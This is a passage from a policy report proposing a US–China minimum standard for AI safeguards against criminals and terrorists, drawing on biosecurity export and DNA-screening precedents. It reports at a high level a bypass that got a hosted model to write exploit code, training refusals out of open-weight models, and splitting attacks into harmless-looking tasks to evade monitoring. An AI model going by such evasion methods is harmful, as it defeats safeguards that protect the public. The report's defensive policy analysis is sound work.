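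The group has no treaty and no inspectors, but its members tell one another when they refuse a licence. The others are expected to consult the member that refused before approving essentially the same sale, so a buyer turned away by one country can't simply try the next.

China is not a member, but in 2002 it adopted its own export list for dual-use biology, which is very similar to the group's. This precedent is encouraging because Beijing took up most of a Western standard without joining the group that wrote it. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that export controls were still among the most contested subjects in Geneva in August, because some governments want easier access to materials and technology while others want to keep the right to refuse it.

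Laboratory rules were written for a different reason, to keep staff from infecting themselves or letting a germ escape. Most countries sort laboratories into four levels of protection, with the deadliest germs in the fourth. These rules did little about theft or fraud. In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an American white supremacist, ordered plague bacteria by post on the letterhead of a laboratory he had invented. Prosecutors had to charge him with fraud, because owning the bacteria was legal. The United States has since made laboratories register before they can hold listed germs, and the FBI checks the people who handle them. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 bars individuals from buying or possessing certain listed agents and equipment.

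### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Locking up stored germs offers less protection if someone can order the germs' genes. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that scientists built the poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002, and that private companies then took the first steps against misuse.

A customer orders synthetic DNA by sending the supplier its sequence as a string of letters. The supplier's software compares it with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and the supplier checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. The supplier then fills the order, or refuses it and reports the customer. Most orders match nothing and are filled without further review.

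In the United States, screening is compulsory for only part of the market. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and place deceptive orders to test the suppliers. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

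It does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and a supplier that sells only to them can skip screening. Skipping it saves money, so firms that screen have to compete against firms with lower costs. Several large American suppliers have therefore asked Congress to regulate the whole market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January that would have the Commerce Department do so, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), but Congress has not passed it.

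China's Biosecurity Law requires some sensitive purchases to be registered, but it does not itself require suppliers to screen DNA orders. Some Chinese companies screen them voluntarily, partly because foreign customers expect it. A ministry could make screening compulsory by regulation, so American negotiators should ask whether one has done so or plans to.

The number of suppliers that screen is a poor guide to how much protection there is. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. More than 80% of suppliers should screen, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80% screen, that 90% of those would catch a particular order, and that a terrorist picks his supplier at random. Then

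> the chance that his order gets through = 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%

If a buyer tries three suppliers, each with the same independent chance of filling his order, at least one order gets through about 63% of the time. If suppliers report suspicious orders, his first order has a 72% chance of bringing him to the attention of the police. But if he knows which supplier doesn't screen, he can order there and succeed every time, even if 99% of the others screen. Joshua and colleagues therefore also want suppliers and governments to avoid revealing which suppliers have weak screening.

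These targets are far from being met. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

### What an AI floor could copy

A shared safety floor is the minimum that each government would require of its own developers. The biological examples suggest that such a floor needs a national duty, a common technical standard and some way to find the weakest company. In each example, at least one of these is missing or incomplete.

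| Arrangement | National duty | Common standard | Way to find the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Article IV, with no deadline | None | None; states make voluntary annual declarations |
| Australia Group | Export licences under each member's law | Shared lists | Members report refusals to one another, but nobody inspects |
| US policy on synthetic DNA | Only for recipients of federal life sciences money | NIST standards | NIST sends test orders |
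| A possible AI floor | A law in each country by an agreed date | The same tests, run in the same way | Each government tests all its own developers |

The two governments could borrow the wording of Article IV for the duty and add a deadline, which Article IV lacks. Making the floor a condition of government contracts would be quicker than passing a law, and both governments are large customers. But a contract rule would not cover developers that don't sell to the state, just as the American DNA policy does not cover suppliers with only private customers.

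The standard could come from an international body. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends aligning American DNA rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), to which both countries' standards bodies belong. With an ISO standard, neither government would have to adopt the other's text. The standard would be slow to develop, so the two sides would need something simpler in the meantime.

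To find the company with the weakest safeguards, government testers could pose as customers and ask for dangerous help, much as NIST will send test orders to DNA suppliers. They should tell the company and its government which requests got through, but criminals could use a published ranking to choose a company. If the results stay secret, though, a government could hide how badly its own companies did. Each side might publish how many companies failed and how long they took to fix the problem, without naming them.

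None of this includes inspection by the other side. A duty to stop private criminals is still easier to trust than a ban on a government's own weapons, because each government would benefit from carrying it out anyway. The Soviet programme is an obvious objection, but Moscow was hiding weapons it wanted, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals to have a model that can empty its banks. Trust is weakest where the duty hurts a company the government is proud of, for instance by delaying the release of a leading open-weight model, so a protocol would most need some checks there.

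Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, show another limit. The new American policy requires these machines to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. Open-weight models cannot be locked in this way, because users can train refusals away. Pan and Cheng see locally run models as a reason to give up on arms-control methods and instead tax developers according to the risk their models pose. A tax might make developers more careful, but officials would need the same capability tests to set it.

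A minimum standard for AI safeguards would also need regular updates. In October 2025 researchers reported that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past DNA screening software in computer tests. They had not shown that the proteins would be dangerous, but screening companies learned of the problem early and released fixes before the paper appeared. If someone found a way around their safeguards, AI developers in both countries could similarly warn one another privately and agree on a publication date.

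## Rules for companies that keep their models on their own servers

A shared safety floor is easiest to apply to hosted models, because the companies that run them have offices, staff and computers in the United States or China and must obey the law there. If a government orders such a company to switch off a model, the company can do so the same day. A floor for these companies needs six clauses, on testing before release, identifying customers, stronger checks for dangerous functions, monitoring and closing accounts, protecting weights, and reporting to the government. Both countries already do some of this. The United States has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements, while China has binding rules written mainly to control content.

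### The executive order and the Fable episode

The main American text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It instructs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

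An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Many companies wanted a shorter review because models develop so quickly, according to *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026). If cyber abilities double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, 30 days is about a fifth of the doubling time and 90 days is nearly two-thirds. A more serious weakness is that the test covers only cyber skills. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model.

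Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two versions of a model it had released on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Before the order, researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code to exploit a flaw. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

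Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also disputed the reason for the order, arguing in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. When it later tested other models, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, every one could write the same exploit code. That is a good argument against the recall if the tests were fair, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

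The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a letter from the commerce secretary saying that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose licensing if Anthropic broke these promises.

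OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the voluntary framework is now voluntary in name only. The Center is a critic of the administration, but its description fits these two cases well. Washington could evidently act quickly on a promise to hold back a dangerous hosted model. But a president could also use this power against a company he disliked, or stop using it.

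The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August. It had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. American negotiators will need an answer, and a text the Chinese side can read, before they can propose a common rule based on the framework.

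### Why nationality is a poor test for criminals

The export order excluded people by nationality, which is very weak evidence of whether someone is a criminal. Suppose a model has 60 million foreign users and 40 million American users, and one in 100,000 of each group is a criminal. Excluding foreigners would cut off 60 million people to stop 600 criminals, while 400 American criminals would keep their access. If foreign users were twice as likely to be criminals, the order would stop 1,200, but 99.998% of the people it cut off would still be innocent.

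Many of the 600 would also regain access. An internet address or payment card may indicate where a customer is, but not his nationality. Asking for a passport would take time, and a criminal could send a stolen one. The check is harder still when the customer is a business whose software sends requests on behalf of its own staff and clients. Greenberg Traurig advised such businesses to find every internal tool that might call the restricted models and every foreign employee who might use one.

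Criminals may not have been the Commerce Department's main concern. The Indian Express linked the tighter oversight to fears that Chinese, Russian and other military and intelligence agencies would misuse the models. Nationality is a somewhat better proxy for that danger, although a spy can also use someone else's name. A nationality test would be useless in an agreement with China, since each government would be treating the other's citizens as the threat. The floor should exclude people for what they have done, or for failing to show who they are.

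### Partner programmes and the White House Accord

Companies can also restrict a dangerous capability to customers they choose. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which gives organisations early access to Mythos so they can find and repair flaws in their software. On 2 June it expanded the group from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the partners include big technology companies and banks. OpenAI has a comparable programme, Daybreak. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but in September the company said it planned to offer less restrictive safeguards through Daybreak.

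The government's role in choosing partners is disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration. The June order contains no criteria that would make such abuse easy to spot.

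On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole system. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

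The Accord's membership also has gaps. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds, where a criminal may try to open an account. None of the four layers covers customers' identities.

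Since January 2026, a binding California law has required the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights. They must also follow the plan and report critical safety incidents to the state. But each company writes its own plan, so the law sets no common minimum standard.

### What Chinese law already requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, bind any company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China. A provider that finds a customer using the service for illegal activity must warn the customer, restrict their use or end the service. It must also keep records and report the customer to the authorities. Officials can order a provider to suspend a service. Separate rules on synthetic content, in force since January 2023,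 require providers to verify users' identities, for example through a phone or identity card number.

Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment before launch. The assessment mostly concerns what a model writes, so a model that is very good at hacking into banks could still pass. Companies prepare for it using a national standard that lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that undermines state power.

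The Interim Measures do not cover a company that develops a model but does not offer it to the public in mainland China. They might therefore not apply to a developer that gave a dangerous model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or to one that sold access only abroad. Both cases are among the most important for a protocol on non-state actors.

China relies on guidance to address dangerous abilities. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0. The first version, from 2024, advised companies to limit functions that users might abuse and to trace how customers use a system, to prevent its use in making weapons of mass destruction. The second, from 2025, warned that terrorists could get knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from models. Version 3.0 is still guidance, so a company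 can ignore it without breaking the law. But Chinese negotiators can cite these domestic texts when they defend a minimum standard at home.

| Duty | United States | China | Common floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Voluntary cyber tests; California requires companies to follow their own plans | Binding assessment, mostly of content; guidance on weapons | No; neither has a national rule |
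| Identify customers | Company policy | Binding for public services | No; only China has a rule |
| Stronger checks for dangerous functions | Voluntary partner programmes | Guidance | No; neither has a rule |
| Monitor use and close accounts | Company policy; Anthropic's promises to Commerce | Binding for public services | No; only China has a rule |
| Protect weights | Company policy; California requires a published plan | General cybersecurity law; guidance on theft of models | No; neither has a national standard for weights |
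| Report to the government | Anthropic's promises; incident reports in California | Binding for illegal use of public services | In part |
| Suspend a service | Export-control law, as in June | Interim Measures | Yes, in practice |

The two countries are closest on the power to suspend a service, although the American order formally applied only to foreigners. China could meet much of a minimum standard by extending its existing duties to models that companies do not offer to the public. The United States would have to write more new rules, which is awkward for an administration that hoped other countries would adopt its practice.

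### Six clauses for a common floor

> 1. Before a developer sells access to a model that may cross a capability threshold, it tests the model's cyber and biological abilities, first without safety filters and then with them. It gives its own government the results and 30 days' access to the model.

Testing the model without filters indicates what a thief could do with it, and testing it with filters indicates what a customer could do. Together, the tests should stop a company from unknowingly selling a dangerous ability. Legitimate users, including defenders who want to use the model to repair their systems, would wait up to a month longer.

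The test has failed if someone later gets much more out of the model than the testers did. A new bypass alone does not prove this. Specialists spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, and Amazon still found a way past them, but if Anthropic is right, Amazon gained little of use. Anthropic and several partners propose scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes and how easily others could find it. Governments could adopt such a scale, as long as the company does not score its own model.

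> 2. Developers, cloud hosts and resellers verify a customer's identity before they sell access to a model above the threshold. They keep the record for three years.

The clause would make it harder for a banned customer to return or for one buyer to open thousands of accounts. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which could pass for ordinary use. A company that knew who was behind the accounts would probably have noticed sooner. The clause would not stop a criminal with genuine identity documents and a clean record.

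Identity checks would take some privacy from honest customers and give thieves one more store of identity documents to attack. Dissidents and people without papers could lose access altogether. A phone number or payment card should therefore be enough for weaker models. To test the checks, each government could send buyers with invented names and companies and count how many get an account.

> 3. A developer offers restricted functions only to customers who meet published criteria. It tells rejected applicants the reason and lets them appeal.

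An opportunist with a stolen card could then use only the ordinary version of a model. This would burden small defenders most, because a rural hospital or an independent researcher will find it harder to qualify than a large bank. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the US standards institute, NIST, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Such criteria would help small defenders and make political favouritism easier to detect.

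Every additional partner also gives thieves another way to gain access. If each partner independently has a 1% chance per year of having a login stolen, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. These figures are only illustrative. If a login is stolen, the company can at least close the account. The signs of failure would be a partner's login being used in an attack, or a list of partners that did not match the criteria.

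> 4. The company monitors use of the model for signs of intrusion, extortion and weapons work. Except in an emergency, a trained employee reviews an account before the company closes it.

Monitoring catches misuse by customers who passed the identity check. It has to cover a customer's activity over time, because an attacker can split an attack into harmless-looking tasks, as the GTG-1002 operators did. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, and concedes that the policy hurts its standing with customers.

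The employee's review is there because most alarms will be false. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake, then

> the share of flagged requests that are harmful = hd ÷ (hd + (1 − h)f)

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that the filter flags 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Then only about one in 1,000 flagged requests is harmful. A company that automatically closed every flagged account would shut out many harmless users, such as students and programmers. The best measures of failure are how long an attacker keeps an account after the first harmful request, and how often the company first learns of an attack from the victim.

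> 5. A company that holds weights above the threshold protects them well enough to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Every year it hires outsiders to try to steal a dummy model.

A company can help protect its model's weights from insiders by limiting who can reach them, and from hackers by limiting how fast data can leave the servers. Copying a one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours at a billion bits per second but about 93 days at a million, which gives the company time to notice. Text answers are tiny compared with the weights, so a well-designed speed limit need not slow customers down much. A speed limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a drive, so the company also needs to control physical access to the machines.

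Most of these rules would hardly affect customers, but they would slow down the company's own researchers. Failures would be much harder to detect than under the other clauses, because a thief may never reveal that he has a copy of the model. The annual exercise would give some warning. A developer can also train a model to give a distinctive answer to a secret question, then ask suspicious services that question to check whether they are running a stolen copy.

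> 6. A company tells its own government within 24 hours if it suspects that someone has copied the weights, and within 72 hours if it finds that a customer has used the model in a serious attack or weapons project.

Reports let the police act and let officials warn other companies that the same attacker may approach them. A report does not stop an attack by itself, and it can expose an innocent customer to investigation. The clause should cover only the acts named in the protocol, and it should require a legal order before a company hands over private conversations. China's existing reporting duty is much broader because it covers any illegal activity, which can include speech. The protocol would not narrow that duty, but it should not give Beijing a reason to ask American companies for equally broad reports.

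If a government first learns of a theft from the press, it has clear evidence that the company either did not notice the theft or failed to report it. A year without reports is harder to interpret, because there may have been no attacks or companies may not have been looking for them. Officials could compare the reports with police files. Whenever investigators had found a company's model on a suspect's computer and the company had reported nothing, officials could ask it about the case.

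## Rules for models whose weights anyone can download

Most of the six clauses for hosted models rely on a company that runs the model for its users, but anyone with published weights can run the model themselves. Pan and Cheng concluded that detection of misuse for weapons work had "gone out the window" with models people can run on their own hardware.

Mistakes in open-weight models are also harder to correct. When someone finds a way past a hosted model's safeguards, the company can update its filters, as Anthropic did with Fable. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it or stop users from altering its safeguards. The developer can only publish a safer version, which a criminal has no reason to use.

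Honest users benefit from having their own copy of a model. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and a researcher can study how it works. Any restriction on open weights would affect these users too, which is one reason this clause is the hardest to write.

### Who publishes the strongest open models

Chinese laboratories supplied nearly all of the world's up-to-date open-weight language models in July 2026, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* The main developers include Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reported that within a day of its release, K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building the visible parts of websites. That leaderboard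 measures one narrow skill, and on Epoch AI's broader index, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first part of 2026.

Open release is a way for Chinese developers to get their models into other companies' products at home and abroad. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July to "encourage open-source", though in the same speech he warned about how fast AI was advancing.

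The US government also wants other countries to build on its companies' models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 credits open models with "geostrategic value" and promises them a supportive environment. An article in Just Security argues that if American developers stopped publishing weights, Chinese models would replace theirs. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to build a frontier model, so they will adapt whichever open one they can get. This is a strong argument against either country restricting open weights on its own, but a weaker one against a limit that both adopt.

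### Beijing's draft export rules

Reuters reported in July that China's commerce ministry had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on foreign access, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts.

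The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the details. The draft would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of any model that meets one of these conditions:

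- its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top 10 in certain capabilities at the time of export.

In a statement reprinted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry said its reason was that attack technologies like these could endanger China and the rest of humanity if "non-state actors" or malicious entities got hold of them. The statement concerns China's export law, not the dialogue with Washington, but American negotiators could quote it because the purpose is almost the same as the one Bessent gave in May.

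The draft is much more lenient toward open-weight models than its thresholds suggest. A developer that wanted to open-source a restricted technology would automatically get a licence almost as soon as it applied. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so the draft would not restrict Kimi K3, even though the model exceeds the parameter limit. Banned technologies would not qualify for the automatic licence, but it is unclear when a general-purpose model that is good at hacking would count as banned.

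Size and rank are also poor measures of danger. The ministry intends to take technologies off the list when they are no longer advanced, which makes sense for protecting a commercial lead but not for keeping older models from criminals.

One part of the package is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives the licensing of model weights as an example. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites a report by a social media account affiliated with state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed the registration for open release. The rest of the package was still a proposal as of 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine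 And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models but is not doing so, and the registrations fit that reading.

Some Chinese companies have become more cautious on their own. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced new models' offensive cyber abilities before release. Safety may not be the only motive, since Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. But the danger is real. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

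### Washington's exemption

The US government has done less. President Trump's June order, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, rules out compulsory licensing for the development or "publication" of models. On 4 August officials told the leading American companies that the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. They also said they were considering extending the tests to open models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. People cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) said an open model might have to undergo review if its capabilities jumped.

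Some officials had wanted to go further and restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Lawfare reported that Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Sanctions might hurt a Chinese developer or stop American businesses from using its models, but they would do little to stop a criminal from downloading those models.

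Neither the United States nor China has stopped its developers from publishing their most capable models, though China has come closer to having a system for doing so. The American tests cover hosted models but exempt open weights. China's draft rules cover the transfer of weights but exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. If both governments wrote their present rules into a protocol, an American company could still publish dangerous weights without testing them.

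### Whether to raise the subject with China

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think it "would be a mistake" for Washington to use the talks to press China to restrict open models. They argue that Beijing would see this as a backdoor attempt to hold back Chinese companies, and that Washington places no such restrictions on its own. They also oppose trading advanced chips for limits on Chinese open models. Pressure might also end the talks, although the paper does not predict this. A government that thought the talks were meant to weaken its industry would have little reason to continue them.

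If the protocol did not cover open weights, both governments could accept it easily, and researchers, start-ups and smaller countries would lose nothing. But a criminal who could not get an account with a hosted model could wait for an open one to catch up, which for cyber skills has recently taken four to seven months. The protocol's identity checks and monitoring would protect against him only until then. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea", but argues that this is no reason to exempt them from all requirements to reduce risk. That seems right, because there are several measures short of a ban.

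MacCarthy and Schonander favour joint work on the security of open models, and accept that release restrictions might be discussed once there is more trust. They wrote in July, before Beijing published a draft that lists non-state actors as a reason for control. American negotiators could now ask how the draft would apply to a dangerous open-weight model, and offer to place the same duty on American developers. But their position would be weak while Washington exempts open models from its own tests.

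### Safeguards, tests and delays

Joint research on safeguards would be the easiest measure to agree on, because it would not require any company to hold back a model. Users can train a model to stop refusing requests, but developers can also leave material about attacks out of the training data, so a criminal would have to supply the missing knowledge. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this balanced cost and effectiveness well but was "not perfect", and that no existing method removes the risk completely.

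Such a model may also be less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks to find flaws in their own systems. The researchers would have to share some methods of breaking safeguards, though they could do much of the work on small models with harmless test material. Both governments would probably accept a project like this. The research could take years to produce a dependable method, if it ever did, and developers would go on publishing models in the meantime.

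Tests before release could start much sooner. They are useful because the developer can still decide not to publish. Testers would have to remove the safeguards first, as with hosted models, and give the model the tools an attacker would use. This takes time and expertise that a university or small company may not have, so the duty to test should apply only to models that might cross a threshold. Someone who makes minor changes to a model that has already passed should not have to repeat the whole test.

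Beijing could add test results to the registration it already requires. Washington could extend its voluntary tests to open models, but making them mandatory would be harder. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has said that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Voluntary American tests paired with compulsory Chinese ones would look unequal, though that might be as much as the two sides could manage at first.

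A test does little good if the developer publishes the model whatever the result. If the result is worrying, the developer could delay publication while defenders repair their systems. Z.ai did something similar in August, when it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. A protocol could require developers to offer a model with a worrying result only as a hosted service for the first 90 days. This would lengthen the recent lag in cyber skills to about seven to ten months, if criminals had no quicker route.

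Start-ups that compete by releasing models quickly would lose most from a delay. Users in smaller countries would get the model later, but their banks and hospitals would benefit from the repairs if they received the warnings too. Some danger would remain after the repairs, because a model like GLM-5.3 can also turn newly published fixes into attacks, and no warning before its release could cover flaws discovered afterwards.

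Defenders in both countries would need to know what to repair. Anthropic left Chinese institutions out of Project Glasswing, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. Instead of sharing the model, the two sides could exchange reports of the flaws it finds. Beijing would have to replace its automatic licence with a waiting period for a few models, which it might accept if American developers had to wait as long.

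### A ban on publishing the most dangerous weights

Delaying the release of a model's weights is much less useful against biological weapons, because defenders can't make people immune to a new pathogen the way they can patch software. The strongest case for never releasing them is that the model could help experts create such a pathogen. The damage might be enormous, and a three-month delay would hardly reduce it.

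This option also has the greatest drawbacks. Independent researchers could no longer inspect the model on their own computers, and companies that sell hosted models would face less competition. Smaller countries would depend on companies in the United States and China, and either government could cut off their access. The June order on Fable gave them good reason to worry about this.

Neither government would accept a general ban on publishing frontier models, but both are more likely to accept a ban on publishing models with a few specific dangerous capabilities. China's October draft would already prohibit exports of some AI attack technology and, in its biomedical section, of methods for making pathogens more dangerous. American developers that don't publish their best models would lose little from this ban, so Beijing would probably insist on a threshold that few models reach. The ban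 should end when an equivalent model is freely available elsewhere, because it would then burden honest users without keeping the capability from criminals.

Using the three steps proposed earlier (Watch, Restrict and Withhold), a clause that combines tests, delay and a narrow ban could read:

> Before a developer publishes the weights of a model that may cross a capability threshold, it tests the model's cyber and biological abilities with the safeguards removed and gives its own government the results. If the model reaches the Restrict step for cyber attacks, the developer offers it only as a hosted service for 90 days and reports the flaws it finds to those who can fix them. If the model reaches the Restrict step for biology, or the Withhold step for either, the developer does not publish the weights. Its government reviews the decision every six months.

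The Restrict step requires companies to check who their customers are, which is impossible once a model's weights are published. For cyber attacks, the clause ends those checks after 90 days because defenders will have had time to make repairs. There is no similar reason to end them for biology.

### Models already published

Transpacifica points out that removing a published model's files from the developer's website would have no practical effect, because other people would still have copies online. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says the Chinese draft does not require businesses to stop using models they have already downloaded.

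Governments can still regulate the companies that run published models for other people. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to deal with misuse. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The identity and monitoring rules for developers that host their own models could also apply to cloud companies that sell access to dangerous open-weight models.

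These rules would work best for very large models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so

> chips needed to hold the model = 2,800 ÷ 80 = 35

These chips would cost about $1.1 million at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter would reduce the number of chips to 18, and someone willing to wait longer for answers could use cheaper machines. Many criminals would still find it easier to rent chips from a cloud company, which gives the company a chance to notice them. These checks would not cover smaller models that run on a home computer.

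Websites that distribute models could remove versions that someone has retrained for crime. Copies would survive elsewhere, but an inexperienced criminal might have more trouble finding one. Because new tools can make an old model more capable, governments could also periodically retest published models and share the results so that defenders know what the models can do.

Developers could bear some of the cost of defence. Besides their tax on risky models, Pan and Cheng suggest credits for companies that fund work against weapons proliferation or build tools for it. A company that has published a powerful model could earn such credits by helping to detect attacks that use it. The credits might make a company readier to help, but they could also let it make up, at little expense, for publishing a model it should have withheld. They should therefore not replace the test before release.

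## Incident alerts and joint action against attackers

Tests, customer checks and delayed releases will not stop every attacker, so the two governments also have to decide what to do once an attack has begun. They can warn each other and help each other catch the people responsible.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open an incident channel for the warnings. As of 17 November, neither had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Washington and Moscow had to answer similar questions about nuclear accidents, and their answers are a good place to start.

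### What Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other

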